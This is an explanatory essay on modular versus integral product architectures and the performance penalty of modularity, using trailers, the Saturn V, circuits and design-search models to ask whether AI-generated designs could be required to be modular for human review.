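# Modular and integral product architectures and the performance cost of modularity

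## What modular and integral designs are, and why AI designs might be required to be modular

A product's architecture is the scheme that assigns its functions to physical components and connects those components. In a modular architecture, each component performs one function and connects to others through interfaces that let either side change without affecting the other, as with an expansion card in a personal computer. In an integral architecture, components share functions, or fit together so closely that changing one forces changes in others. A modern car's body is integral because one shell serves as both frame and skin.

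Manufacturers have weighed modular against integral designs for decades, because the choice affects how easily people can repair, vary and test a product, and how light, compact or fast it can be. AI systems that produce engineering designs add a new reason to compare the two. Such a system may design a machine that nobody can understand as a whole, and one remedy would be to require its designs to be modular, so that people can inspect them piece by piece. The value of this requirement depends largely on how much it reduces performance.

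### Functions, components and interfaces

Much of the vocabulary comes from *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995), a conceptual paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Ulrich defines a functional element as one thing that the product does, stated without naming the part that does it. He lists six for a trailer towed behind a car: connect to the vehicle, protect the cargo from weather, minimise air drag, support the cargo loads, suspend the trailer's structure, and transfer the loads to the road. A component is a separable part or subassembly, though he also applies the term to any distinct region of a product, such as a software subroutine or one area of a microchip. An interface is where two components interact, either through contact, as in a bolted joint, or without it, as in the infrared link between a remote control and a television.

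An architecture is modular if its functional elements map one-to-one onto components and the interfaces between components are de-coupled, meaning that one component can be changed without having to change its neighbour to keep the product working. An architecture that fails either condition is integral. Ulrich counts only changes that modify a component in some useful way, because almost no interface would be de-coupled if every possible change counted. In his example, raising the temperature of one part by 1,000°C would disrupt nearly any neighbour.

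His modular trailer has a box, a fairing, a hitch, a bed, springs and wheels, each with one function. His integral trailer has an upper and a lower half-shell with slots cut into them, and the strips of material between the slots act as leaf springs. The cargo hangs on straps from the springs in the upper half, and the axle sits on the spring in the lower half. Covers close the slots, and a nosepiece carries the hitch. The same shell keeps out the rain, bears the load and provides the suspension.

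The difference matters when a manufacturer wants variety. If customers can choose whether to have the drag-reducing feature, and can also choose between two vehicle connections, three kinds of weather protection, three load ratings and three grades of suspension, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 distinct trailers. A component needs one version for each combination of options for the functions it serves. The nosepiece of the integral trailer, for instance, contributes to the vehicle connection, the drag and the load rating, so it needs 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions. Each half-shell contributes to the weather protection, the load rating and the suspension, so it needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

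| Modular trailer | Types needed | Integral trailer | Types needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairing | 1 | Upper half | 27 |
| Hitch | 2 | Lower half | 27 |
| Box | 3 | Nosepiece | 12 |
| Bed | 3 | Cargo straps | 3 |
| Spring assembly | 3 | Slot covers | 3 |
| Wheel assembly | 1 | Wheel assembly | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **Total** | **73** |

(Ulrich gives the modular total as 12, but the items in his own list add up to 13. Nothing in the argument turns on it.)

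The integral trailer need not be much more expensive to build in all its variants. Ulrich points out that a factory with computer-controlled rolling and laser cutting could make any of the 73 types of part on demand without special tooling. Flexible machinery helps an inspector less. If the modular design's interfaces really are de-coupled, approving its 13 types of part and the joints between them covers most of what is needed to approve 108 trailers. The integral design requires the inspector to examine 73 types, and nobody can judge the strength or suspension of a half-shell without knowing how the other half and the nosepiece contribute.

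### Most products are mixed

Few real products are wholly modular or wholly integral. Ulrich describes high-performance motorcycles that have no separate frame because the engine and gearbox casing holds the machine together, but whose ignition system is still a set of ordinary replaceable parts. The designers gave up modularity only where keeping it would have reduced performance the most.

Whether a product counts as modular also depends on the level of detail at which it is examined. A tyre is highly integral inside, but together with its wheel it is a module of a trailer. If every washer counts as a component, no product has a one-to-one mapping between functions and components. Ulrich deals with this by imagining the product in its smallest pieces and asking whether any grouping of them into subassemblies would match the functions one-to-one. A modularity rule would likewise have to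 specify the level at which parts must be separable. If that level were too high, the rule would do almost nothing, because each "module" could still be too entangled inside to understand.

Ulrich distinguishes three types of modular architecture. In a slot architecture, every interface is different, as with a car's radio and speedometer. In a bus architecture, the parts all plug into one common element, like expansion cards in a computer. In a sectional architecture, the parts join to each other through identical interfaces, like lengths of pipe. A reviewer has less to check when there are fewer kinds of interface, but standardised interfaces may add material and redundancy.

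The Open Group's *Product Architecture*, guidance from an industry standards consortium, treats modularity (how independently the parts behave) and integrality (how consistently the parts behave as a whole) as separate properties, each a matter of degree, so a system can have a good deal of both. This usefully corrects the view that modular and integral are opposite ends of a single scale, although any one joint between parts still involves a trade-off between the two.

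### The design structure matrix

The usual tool for recording these dependences is the design structure matrix, or DSM, a square table that lists a system's components down the side and again across the top. In the two below, a cross means that changing the component at the head of the column forces a change in the component at the start of the row. (Some engineers use the opposite convention.)

Standard bolt patterns join four parts of the modular trailer. The only dependence left between them is that a bed rated for heavier loads needs stiffer springs. Ulrich assumed there was no such dependence when he counted the possible variants, but he conceded in a footnote that it may exist in practice.

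| Modular | Box | Bed | Springs | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Box** | – | | | |
| **Bed** | | – | | |
| **Springs** | | × | – | |
| **Wheels** | | | | – |

Suppose a designer wants to make the same trailer lower and more compact to reduce drag. The designer lowers the bed between the wheels and puts the springs in pockets cut into the bed. The wheels turn inside arches in the box, and a slot in the box grips the edge of the bed and matches its thickness exactly.

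| Integral | Box | Bed | Springs | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Box** | – | × | × | × |
| **Bed** | | – | × | × |
| **Springs** | × | × | – | |
| **Wheels** | × | × | | – |

Each part still has one job, so only the coupled interfaces make the design integral. Nine of the twelve possible dependences are now present, up from one. Larger wheels require larger arches in the box and a narrower bed, and the new arches change how far the springs can travel, so replacing the wheels affects all four parts.

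The Open Group recommends the DSM for measuring how modular a system is, and the crudest such measure is a count of the crosses in the matrix. The matrix records only the dependences that somebody knows about, which is a weakness that matters for safety. Heat or magnetism can couple parts whose shapes are unrelated, so reviewers would have to test whether the parts are really independent where a cell is empty, particularly if the system that produced the design also filled in the matrix.

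### Local and global performance

Ulrich distinguishes local measures of performance, which depend on one small region of a product, from global measures, which depend on most or all of its components. The brightness of the trailer's tail light is a local measure because it depends almost entirely on the lamp. Global measures include mass, size, drag, noise and power consumption. Ulrich's central claim about performance is that a modular architecture allows designers to optimise local measures, but only an integral one allows them to optimise global measures. Integral designs do this, he argues, through function sharing, where one component does several jobs, and geometric nesting, where components fit tightly around one another.

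His reasons for local measures are, by his own account, more practical than theoretical. A separate lamp can be a standard lamp that a supplier has refined for years. If it isn't standard, engineers can at least develop and test it without worrying about the rest of the trailer.

This brings in a distinction that runs through all the evidence, between the best attainable design and the best found design. The best attainable design is the best one that exists within the rules of the task. The best found design is the best one that a limited search actually reaches. Write *D* for the set of all designs that would do the job, *M* for the modular ones among them, and *f* for some measure on which more is better. Because *M* is a part of *D*,

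max *f* over *M* ≤ max *f* over *D*.

The modularity penalty is the gap between the two sides when each is represented by its best attainable design. It may be zero, but it cannot be negative, since a rule that only removes options cannot improve the best option. The inequality need not hold for designs that people find with finite time and money. A team that can work on each part separately may make more progress in a year than a team that has to retune everything after each change, and its modular design may then outperform the integral one. Ulrich's case for local performance is practical in this sense. Modular products can therefore do better in some industry even if the penalty is large, and a proof that the best attainable design is integral does not show that any particular team would find it.

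A design generator (an AI system or other automated method that produces designs from a specification) may search far more widely than a human team. If so, it would need modularity less as an aid to search, and modularity's performance penalty at the limit would matter more.

Ulrich wrote that in most cases the benefit of simpler project management dwarfs the performance penalty. He supported this with examples and reasoning but no measurements. The benefit he considered goes to the organisation that designs the product, whereas modularity in AI-generated designs would mainly benefit the people who have to check the work.

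### The safety case for a modularity rule

An AI system might design a machine, chip or program that its reviewers cannot analyse as a whole. If the design had to be modular, they could check each part against a statement of its purpose, and check separately that the interfaces carry only what they should. If a part looked suspect or they could not understand it, they could replace it with one from a source they trust, and the rest would still work.

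Modularity can greatly reduce the number of conditions that need to be examined. Ten components that can each be in ten conditions have ten billion joint conditions. If the components affect one another only through fixed interfaces, there are a hundred separate conditions to examine, plus the interfaces. Ulrich describes the same contrast in product testing. Engineers can test the components of a modular product independently, then test the assembled product to catch unexpected interactions, which one or two local changes will usually fix. With an integral product, they must test the components together.

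The closest published arguments do not go quite as far as this proposal. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, consider AI systems that design physical products with high autonomy. They start from the idea that people need not trust an opaque system if they understand what it has designed. They therefore call for "explainable design", meaning results that the responsible people understand well enough to assess their safety, and for a narrowly constrained space of solutions, which reduces the number of possible errors and the opportunities for manipulation. They also want testing, because human understanding is fallible. They do not mention modularity, but it would be one way to make designs explainable and constrain the space of solutions. Whether it is a good way is partly an empirical question about how people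 come to understand machines.

Chip engineers and academics from Meta, New York University and Stanford report that students and designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Academia x Industry*). They consider this worse in chips than in software, because a company can patch a program after release, while correcting a fault in silicon is extremely expensive.

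Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, discusses modularity in the AI system that does the designing. He argues that even AI systems far more capable than people could safely provide engineering design as a service if developers built the service from task-focused components: one to converse with the client, another to turn informal wishes into technical specifications, and a core that generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. How far to integrate these components would depend partly on the value of modularity for isolating faults and making functions transparent. A rule requiring AI designs to be modular would be meant to secure the same benefits in the products, but a modular design service could still produce an integral engine. For the products, Drexler relies on other safeguards, including AI-supported screening and thorough reports to users and regulators on how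 a proposal might fail.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction, again for AI systems and not for what they design. The work closest to the replacement half of the proposal is in software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes that AI systems construct programs from modules that people have certified. The paper notes that loosely defined interfaces in existing services that chain applications together often lead to unpredictable behaviour, so the modules' interfaces would need contracts that a machine can check. It also notes that certifying thousands of modules is a great deal of work, and that the compromise of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, showed that a widely trusted component may depend on one overburdened volunteer.

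The most obvious objection to the safety case is that a system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. Drexler (2015) warned of this in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, an earlier report on limiting the risks of advanced AI. His warning was again about AI systems, but it also applies to bridges and circuits. A modularity rule addresses the problem only to the extent that the interfaces capture every way the parts affect one another.

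Another objection is that reviewers may not need to understand a design if they can verify it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) treats AI as an untrusted generator whose output enters the workflow only after passing a deterministic check. If the check is sound, any design that passes meets its formal specification, regardless of what produced it or how tangled it is. In a worked example, an AI-generated program defines the shape of a wing spar (the main beam of an aircraft's wing). The check establishes that the geometry conforms within a declared scope, but people must still judge whether the spar is adequate as engineering. A modularity rule therefore adds little where engineers can write down the whole requirement and check it, and more where they cannot. Single parts with narrow specifications are likely to be easier to check in this way than whole machines.

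Requiring modularity is in tension with another recommendation in the safety literature. Göpfert and colleagues recommend emphasizing optimal designs, because a feature that does not evidently contribute to the objective may serve a second, harmful purpose. Modular designs often include material that an optimal design would leave out. Reviewers who insist on modularity would have to accept some of this extra material, even though it could contain an unwanted function.

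### When a penalty is decisive

A loss of performance matters to the argument only if it is decisive, meaning large enough to settle whether a design meets its requirement or whether a buyer or user chooses it over its rivals. If the best modular trailer weighs 520 kg and the best integral one 480 kg, the modular trailer is about 8% heavier. That difference is decisive under a legal limit of 500 kg, because only the integral trailer is allowed on the road. If the limit is 600 kg, both are allowed, and the heavier trailer might just use a little more fuel. Whether the difference affects sales depends on which manufacturers are required to build modular trailers. If all of them are, none loses a sale to an integral trailer, though all the trailers are heavier than they could have been.

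A percentage is therefore of little use without a named measure and a threshold. To judge the rule, one needs to know how large the penalty is for mass, size, power or speed in particular kinds of product, and whether the figure compares the best possible designs or only those that people have built. One also needs evidence that reviewers understand and repair modular designs better, since without that benefit even a small penalty is not justified. The motorcycle example suggests also checking whether the regions where integration is worthwhile are small enough that a rule could exempt them and still leave most of the machine open to inspection.

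## Why an integral design can perform better in theory

Requiring a design to be modular cannot raise the best achievable performance, because the requirement only rules out options. The performance loss depends on how far the best overall design is from the nearest modular one, and on how steeply performance falls between them.

### When the penalty is zero or small

Requiring a modular design carries no performance penalty if the best unrestricted design is already modular, because the requirement then excludes only designs that are no better. The penalty is small if the optimum is flat, meaning that designs some way from the best one perform almost as well.

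In a battery-powered machine, a thicker cable to the motor weighs more but wastes less energy as heat, so the battery can be smaller. If *A* is the cable's cross-section, the cable's mass is proportional to *A*, and the mass of battery needed to cover the losses is proportional to 1/*A*. The total is lowest where the two masses are equal, for example at 1 kg each. If a standard connector only accepts cable with a 10% larger cross-section, the masses become 1.1 kg and 0.91 kg, and the total rises from 2 kg to 2.01 kg, which is less than half a percent. If the only cable that fits has twice the optimal cross-section, the total is 2.5 kg, or 25% more. Near a smooth optimum, the performance loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, so small compromises add little mass. If the best design is at a hard limit, such as the inside of a case, the performance loss can grow in direct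 proportion to the distance, or the modular design may not fit at all.

Tyburec, Zeman and colleagues (2020), in *Modular-topology optimization with Wang tilings*, calculated the penalty for a truss, a framework of straight bars, 8 units long and 3 high, with a hinge at each bottom corner and a load at the middle of the top edge. They divided it into 24 squares and required the squares to come from a limited set of repeated blocks. This is a different sense of "modular" from Ulrich's, since all the blocks do the same job of carrying load. Every design could use the same amount of material. They measured compliance, which is half the work the load does as it bends the structure, so a lower figure means a stiffer truss.

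The lowest possible compliance is 61.9 with no restriction on the bars. It rises to 191.2, about three times as much, with one block repeated 24 times, but only to 62.7, or 1.3% worse, with a set of 16 blocks. Tyburec and colleagues could be sure of the 62.7 figure, at least for trusses symmetrical about the middle, because they evaluated all 524,288 distinct arrangements.

However, the rule was loose enough that the best design used 13 load-bearing kinds of block to fill 24 places. When the same truss was divided into 96 smaller squares and limited to 16 kinds of block, the best design found was 17% worse than the unrestricted one. The figure was 45% for an L-shaped structure with two different loads, and 69% when one set of blocks had to serve both structures. The search behind these three figures could not cover every arrangement, so the true penalties may be smaller. In this model, a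 truss's stiffness is proportional to the mass of its bars, so a designer could make up the 17% by adding 17% more mass.

### Function sharing

Ulrich's frameless motorcycle shows how function sharing saves mass. On a conventional motorcycle, a frame of steel tubes holds the engine, although the cast aluminium casing around the engine and gearbox is already strong. Part of the frame's strength therefore duplicates the casing's. If the frame weighs 15 kg and the casing needs 5 kg of reinforcement to replace it, removing the frame makes the motorcycle 10 kg lighter. Sharing saves mass only if the reinforcement weighs less than the frame.

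Chakrabarti (2001), in *Sharing in Design*, gives the simpler example of a lamp that hangs from its own electrical cable, which both supports and powers the bulb. He argues that "structure sharing" would be a better name, since the two functions remain distinct and only the cable is shared.

The second stage of the Saturn V moon rocket saved weight and length by storing liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen in tanks that shared a single insulated wall, called a common bulkhead. Separate tanks would each have needed an end dome, with a section of outer shell to join them. According to McCutcheon (2021), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, the common bulkhead made the stage nearly 10 feet (3 m) shorter and nearly 9,000 lb (4.1 tonnes) lighter. The finished stage weighed about 40 tonnes empty, so it would have been roughly a tenth heavier without the shared wall.

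The wall was also very hard to make. It needed welds 20 feet long and accurate to 0.011 inches, on metal so thin near the top of the dome that it sagged under its own weight. It had to keep heat from passing between the liquids, so the insulation had to suit both tanks. A change to one tank's diameter or pressure would have forced a change in the wall, and so possibly in the other tank.

### Geometric nesting

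Ulrich's example of geometric nesting is the wheel well of a car, where the wheel, suspension, brake and bodywork fit so closely that the wheel has barely enough room to move up and down. The tight fit reduces drag and improves the car's appearance, but it also couples the parts. The air that cools the brake must pass through the same small space, so a slight change to the wheel cover may require a substantial redesign of the brake disc.

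Empty space between neighbouring parts lets each change shape independently. If a tyre has 30 mm of clearance around it, an engineer can fit one that is 20 mm larger without changing the bodywork, but with only 5 mm the bodywork has to change too. Nesting parts to make a product as small as possible removes this clearance, so the parts can no longer change shape independently.

Neither method is worthwhile in every product. Ulrich notes, for example, that a boat anchor holds better if it is heavier. But saving material also saves money in products made in very large numbers, so he expects integral designs in disposable pens and razors as well as in fast motorcycles.

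### The mass, space and delay of interfaces

Even where no two components could share a function, the joints that keep them separable require extra parts. A pipe that comes apart needs a flange on each side of the joint, bolts and a seal, none of which a continuous pipe needs. On the Saturn V's second stage, 636 high-strength bolts joined the tank structure to the skirt below it. Ulrich notes that de-coupled interfaces can add mass and take up space.

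Modularity also adds delays, which matter most in electronics. Suppose a calculation takes 6 nanoseconds on one undivided circuit. If engineers divide the circuit into four modules in a row, and each of the three crossings between modules adds 1 nanosecond, the calculation takes 9 nanoseconds. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2005) notes that when one circuit element has to drive many others, designers may need to insert amplifiers, which take up space, use power and delay the signal.

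Interchangeable modules also affect the rest of the product. According to a table in Whitney's 2004 lecture slides on product architecture, designers who can't predict which module a user will choose have to over-design the other parts to cope with mismatches. The hitch of a modular trailer, for example, has to be strong enough for the heaviest bed anyone might attach.

Lee and Kang (2025), in *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations*, describe the same problem in a family of factory robots. Each robot has its own task and load, so the best dimensions and motor torque differ from robot to robot. If a manufacturer uses one design for a whole group, that design must meet the most demanding task, and the other robots are over-specified. Lee and Kang warn that the mismatch grows with the scale of the system. Strictly speaking, the mismatch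 comes from sharing parts between products. A rule could avoid most of it by requiring a machine to be modular without requiring its modules to fit other machines.

### Does global performance require integration?

Ulrich's claim that global performance "can only be optimized through an integral architecture" is false if taken literally, because the best unrestricted design may be modular. A measure can depend on every component without giving any reason to integrate them. Mass is the obvious case, since a product's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. If the choices about one part do not affect how light another can be, then

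min (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) = min *m*₁ + min *m*₂ + … + min *m*ₙ,

and separate teams can make the lightest possible product by each making their own part as light as possible.

The equation fails when a choice about one part changes what another part needs. For instance, a stronger engine casing lets the designer use a lighter frame or none at all. Ulrich's claim therefore also requires that some part have spare strength, space or another property that a different function could use. Most physical products probably meet this condition to some degree, because any solid part has some strength and takes up space whether or not the designer wants it to. If so, the claim is nearly right about the best possible design, but it doesn't show how much worse the best modular design would be. In his summary table, Ulrich claims only that integral designs "may exhibit higher performance" on global measures.

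A product can be modular even when some of its components depend on each other. If a motor and a computer have to share 100 watts, for example, dividing the power well requires knowledge of both. Once the power is divided, each team can design its component to a fixed allowance.

Ulrich also judges that the benefits of simpler project management far outweigh the penalties in most cases. This is compatible with an integral design performing better in theory, because his judgement concerns a design's total value to a company that has to pay for the work of finding it. He points out that splitting a design problem into independent parts greatly reduces its complexity, and cites evidence that the car manufacturers with the shortest development times specified a component's function and interfaces and left the rest to suppliers.

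Mass was especially important in the Saturn V's second stage. McCutcheon reports that problems building the stage, only some of which came from the shared wall, seemed for a time likely to make NASA miss its deadline for a moon landing. NASA still insisted on a lighter stage because the Apollo payloads had grown far beyond their weight budgets.

### Whitney's argument from power

Ulrich's mechanisms explain what designers gain by integrating, but Whitney, an engineer at MIT, argues that for many machines they have little choice but to integrate. His paper grew out of a disagreement with DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose officials had urged him and his colleagues to design mechanical products the way engineers design digital chips. This approach was attractive because, by his figures, about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into production in three years,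 while a car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years.

Whitney's explanation begins with how chips and machines use power. A digital chip processes signals, and the power in a signal matters only because it represents a 0 or a 1. A car's automatic transmission handles 50 kilowatts or more and an aeroplane about 10 megawatts, and delivering that power is their purpose.

Every machine also has side effects, such as heat, vibration and wear. In a digital circuit, these are usually weak enough to ignore. A circuit that works at 5 volts treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a 0, and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as a 1, so the next element removes a small disturbance. In a mechanical system, the most dangerous side effects have power comparable to the main function's. Whitney gives the example of a jet engine rotor, which will explode unless it is balanced to within about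 a hundredth of a percent.

Back-loading occurs when a component draws enough power from the one before it to change how that one behaves. A propeller, for example, back-loads the turbine that drives it. The strength of the effect depends on the impedances of the two components, where impedance is the ratio of push to flow (voltage to current in a circuit, or torque to speed in a shaft). In a simple electrical circuit, a source with internal resistance *R*ₛ drives a load with resistance *R*ₗ, and the ratio of the two is *r* = *R*ₗ/*R*ₛ. Doubling the load's resistance raises the voltage across it by a fraction 1/(1 + 2*r*). The load receives a fraction 4*r*/(1 + *r*)² of the maximum power the source could deliver.

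| Load resistance ÷ source resistance | Rise in voltage when the load's resistance doubles | Share of maximum power delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0004% |

Matching the two resistances draws the most power from a given source, but it also makes each component's behaviour depend heavily on the other. To make the components independent, a designer has to give up nearly all of that power. Chip designers can accept this loss, and Whitney puts the ratio of the two resistances in their designs at perhaps a million or ten million to one. He writes that the same ratio in a turbine and propeller would require a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a muffin fan.

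The table also suggests a limit to the argument, which is that high power does not rule out modularity. A household socket delivers kilowatts through a standard plug, and switching on a kettle barely affects the lamps because the supply can deliver far more than the kettle takes. Whitney himself includes motors among the few mechanical parts that engineers routinely choose from a catalogue. But keeping the loads independent requires spare capacity, which is practical in a fixed network that serves many users and much harder to provide in a machine that has to be small or light, such as an aircraft.

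Mechanical parts also tend to have several functions. The outer case of an automatic transmission carries the drive load, holds the fluid, reduces noise, keeps the gears, shafts and clutches in position, and supports the output shafts and suspension. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since any rotating shaft that transmits a load also stores energy. Designers also combine functions for efficiency. Whitney argues that a machine with one part for each function would inevitably be too big, too heavy or too wasteful of energy. Even the skin of a Boeing fuselage typically has about four thicknesses, and areas as small as a hand can differ from their neighbours by as little as a millimetre.

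Finally, strong side effects spread beyond the interfaces that designers define. The Saturn V suffered from "pogo", a lengthwise vibration that NASA's *Saturn V*, a set of slides on the rocket's design, attributes to an interaction between the vehicle's structure, propellant feed system and engines. On Apollo 6 it lasted about 35 seconds during the first stage's flight, and on Apollo 13 it caused a second-stage engine to shut down early. An inspector who checked the structure, feed system and engines separately could have approved all three and missed the vibration. Engineers test car transmissions under load for the same reason, since a component that behaves well alone may behave differently in the machine.

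### Why digital logic mostly escapes, and for how long

Digital logic avoids most of these problems because its elements carry little power, barely load one another and perform one logical function each. An element therefore behaves almost the same in a system of millions as it does alone. Engineers can verify a small library of elements once, combine them, and often prove from the rules of logic that the combination is correct.

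Even so, standard cells took up extra space. These were ready-made circuit elements, used from the late 1970s, whose shapes designers did not adjust to fit their neighbours. Whitney reports that chips made this way were larger than earlier hand-fitted designs. He also quotes Carver Mead, a pioneer of the method, who said that highly structured designs clearly outperformed the irregular ones that had been the norm. Both can be true, because a method that wastes some area may still help engineers with limited time find a faster design.

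Whitney expected this advantage to shrink. A chip gives off more power as its switching frequency rises, and more power per unit of area as its elements get smaller. By 2005, heat was already crossing boundaries that designers had treated as closed. Intel was advising computer manufacturers on cooling as well as selling them processors, and Apple's G5 desktop computer needed seven fans. Whitney predicted that as their power rose, chips would become less modular for the same reasons that machines are integral. The later history of the chip industry provides a test of this prediction.

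### When a small penalty becomes a large one

The same percentage penalty can be serious in one product and trivial in another. Consider the final stage of a rocket, which weighs 4 tonnes empty and carries a 5-tonne payload into orbit. The rocket equation,

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

relates the speed that the stage gains (Δ*v*) to the speed of its exhaust (*v*ₑ) and to its total mass before and after it burns its propellant (*m*₀ and *m*₁). If the propellant, the exhaust speed and the required gain in speed are all fixed, the final mass is fixed too, here at 9 tonnes. Every extra kilogram of stage then displaces a kilogram of payload.

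Suppose that making the stage modular adds 10% to its empty mass. The stage now weighs 4.4 tonnes, and the payload it can carry falls by 0.4 tonnes, or 8%, to 4.6 tonnes. If the customer's satellite weighs 4.8 tonnes, the modular stage can't carry it. In general, the percentage of payload lost is the percentage added to the stage's mass multiplied by the ratio of stage mass to payload mass. If the same stage carried a payload of only 1 tonne, the loss would be 40%.

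At the other extreme, extra weight matters little for a stationary pump on a concrete floor. If a modular version weighs 220 kg instead of 200 kg, the owner pays for a little more iron, but the pump moves as much water and uses no more electricity. A 10% loss of efficiency would matter more, because the owner would pay for the extra electricity as long as the pump ran.

The effect can also differ between parts of one machine. According to NASA's slides, carrying one more kilogram of payload on the Saturn V required removing 1 kg from the third stage, 4 kg from the second (5 kg according to McCutcheon) or 14 kg from the first. At those rates, the second stage's shared wall allowed the rocket to carry 0.8 to 1 tonne more payload. The third stage also had a shared wall, while the first stage, where saving a kilogram added the least payload, had two separate tanks. The first stage also burned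 kerosene instead of hydrogen, which may have influenced the choice, but one would expect this pattern if designers integrate where mass matters most.

Extra mass can also compound in vehicles that carry their own energy. Suppose a drone's structure, motors and battery make up three quarters of its total mass and have to grow in proportion to that total. Everything else, including the camera and connectors, makes up the remaining quarter, so adding 100 g of connectors makes the whole drone 400 g heavier.

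### How large a module should be

A tyre is integral inside but modular in use, which shows why a modularity rule need not require every part to be separate. It holds air, bears weight, grips the road and absorbs bumps, and a change to its rubber or internal cords may affect all four functions. Dividing it into a part for each function would probably ruin it. Ulrich notes that a component of one product is a product to its supplier, who can make it as integral as necessary.

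Larger modules can only reduce the penalty or leave it unchanged. Any design that satisfies a rule about small modules also satisfies a looser rule that lets designers merge some of them, so the best design under the looser rule is at least as good. However, larger modules are harder to understand. In the earlier example of ten components with ten conditions each, merging the components into five pairs raises the number of separate conditions from 100 to 5 × 10² = 500. Two groups of five have 200,000, still far fewer than the ten billion of a single integral product. A few small mergers might therefore recover much of the lost performance while leaving a manageable number of conditions to inspect.

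Large integral modules would reduce a reviewer's ability to understand a suspect part more than the ability to replace it. A reviewer who can't work out how a tyre's layers produce its grip can still measure the grip on a test rig, or fit a tyre from another supplier.

### Suh's independence axiom

Some design theorists have argued that good designs should be uncoupled. Ulrich reads Nam Suh, an engineer at MIT, as making modularity an axiom of good design, although Suh did not use Ulrich's terms. If that were right, the best design would always be modular, and modularity would never carry a performance penalty.

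Suh's independence axiom requires a designer to choose design parameters (the quantities the designer can set) that keep the product's functional requirements independent of one another (*Hubcap and ignition switch designs*, 2018). The test uses a matrix whose entries are ∂FRᵢ/∂DPⱼ, the effect on requirement *i* of a small change in parameter *j*. The axiom accepts only diagonal and triangular matrices. In a diagonal matrix, each parameter affects only its own requirement. In a triangular one, some parameters affect more than one requirement, but the designer can still meet every requirement by setting the parameters in the right order.

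Chakrabarti's lamp cable shows how this differs from modularity. If copper wire alone both powers the lamp and holds it up, the designer has one parameter, the thickness of the copper, for two requirements, and cannot change one without the other. Adding a woven sleeve that helps to bear the weight provides a second parameter:

| | Copper thickness | Sleeve thickness |
|---|---|---|
| **Current capacity** | × | |
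| **Strength** | × | × |

This matrix is triangular, so the designer can first make the copper thick enough for the current and then make the sleeve thick enough to supply the remaining strength. The design satisfies the axiom, yet the finished cable is integral by Ulrich's definition because it is one component with two functions.

The axiom therefore concerns how easily a designer can control what a product does. It does not imply that the product will be as light or as small as possible. It is most useful when requirements conflict, as in the paper's two case studies. *Hubcap and ignition switch designs* offers a mathematical basis for the axiom in reply to its critics. It shows that diagonal and triangular matrices preserve independence, but not that the benefits of independence outweigh its drawbacks. Mass is a particular difficulty because nearly every parameter affects it. To treat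 the lowest possible mass as one more independent requirement, a designer would need a parameter that changed only the mass, and a product that is already as light as possible has no such parameter.

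## Simulations of design search and the value of replaceable parts

A modular design can end up better than an integral one, even though its maximum possible performance is lower, because designers with limited time and money may get closer to that maximum. Economists and management researchers have studied this with probability models and computer simulations. In most of these models, designers only try a few redesigns or make one small change at a time, so the results may not apply to a design generator that searches much more thoroughly.

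### Near-decomposability

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and artificial intelligence pioneer. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than interactions between them. He argued that such systems evolve faster because they can keep partial successes.

Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One adds the parts one by one to a single assembly, which falls to pieces whenever a customer interrupts him. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If each step carries a 1% chance of interruption, the first watchmaker needs an average of about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch, and the second about 1,200.

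Both men end up with a working watch and differ only in how they get there. Designers can lose partial progress in much the same way. An engineer who improves the brake in a tightly packed wheel well may lose the gain when a colleague reshapes the wheel cover.

A modular design also loses less performance when the design problem is nearly decomposable, because the links it removes are weak. But removing many weak links can still cause a serious loss.

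### The option to discard a failed part

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, of Harvard Business School, put a value on replaceable parts in *Design Rules* (2000), a study of the computer industry. They treated a redesign like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Designers pay for the attempt but adopt the new version only if it is better than the old one.

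Gaynor and Bradner explain in *Using Real Options to Value Modularity in Standards* why modularity makes the right to accept or reject a new design more valuable. The designers of an interconnected computer must accept or reject a new version as a whole. If the computer is modular, they can adopt a new memory that works well and keep the old processor if its replacement fails. Suppose that redesigning four parts changes the computer's value by +6, −5, +2 and −7 points. The total is −4, so the designers of the interconnected computer reject the new version and gain nothing. The designers of the modular computer keep the two improvements and gain 8 points.

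The average advantage follows from a short calculation. Let *X* be the change in value from one attempt to redesign the whole system, and suppose that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The designers discard the new version if *X* is negative, so their average gain is

E[max(*X*, 0)] = ∫₀^∞ *x* · (1/(*s*√(2π))) e^(−*x*²/2*s*²) d*x* = *s*/√(2π) ≈ 0.40*s*.

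Now suppose that the system consists of *j* modules of equal size, whose values are independent and add up to the value of the whole. Variances of independent quantities add, so each module has variance *s*²/*j* and standard deviation *s*/√*j*. The average gain per module is 0.40*s*/√*j*, and the total is

*j* × 0.40*s*/√*j* = 0.40*s*√*j*.

If *s* is 10 points, one attempt at an undivided system gains 4.0 points on average, while one attempt at each of four modules gains 8.0. If the modular system starts 3 points behind because of its extra material and interfaces, it is 1 point ahead on average after this first round of attempts. One round more than offsets any penalty below 4 points. A penalty of 6 points would take two rounds to overcome, provided the second offered as much room for improvement as the first.

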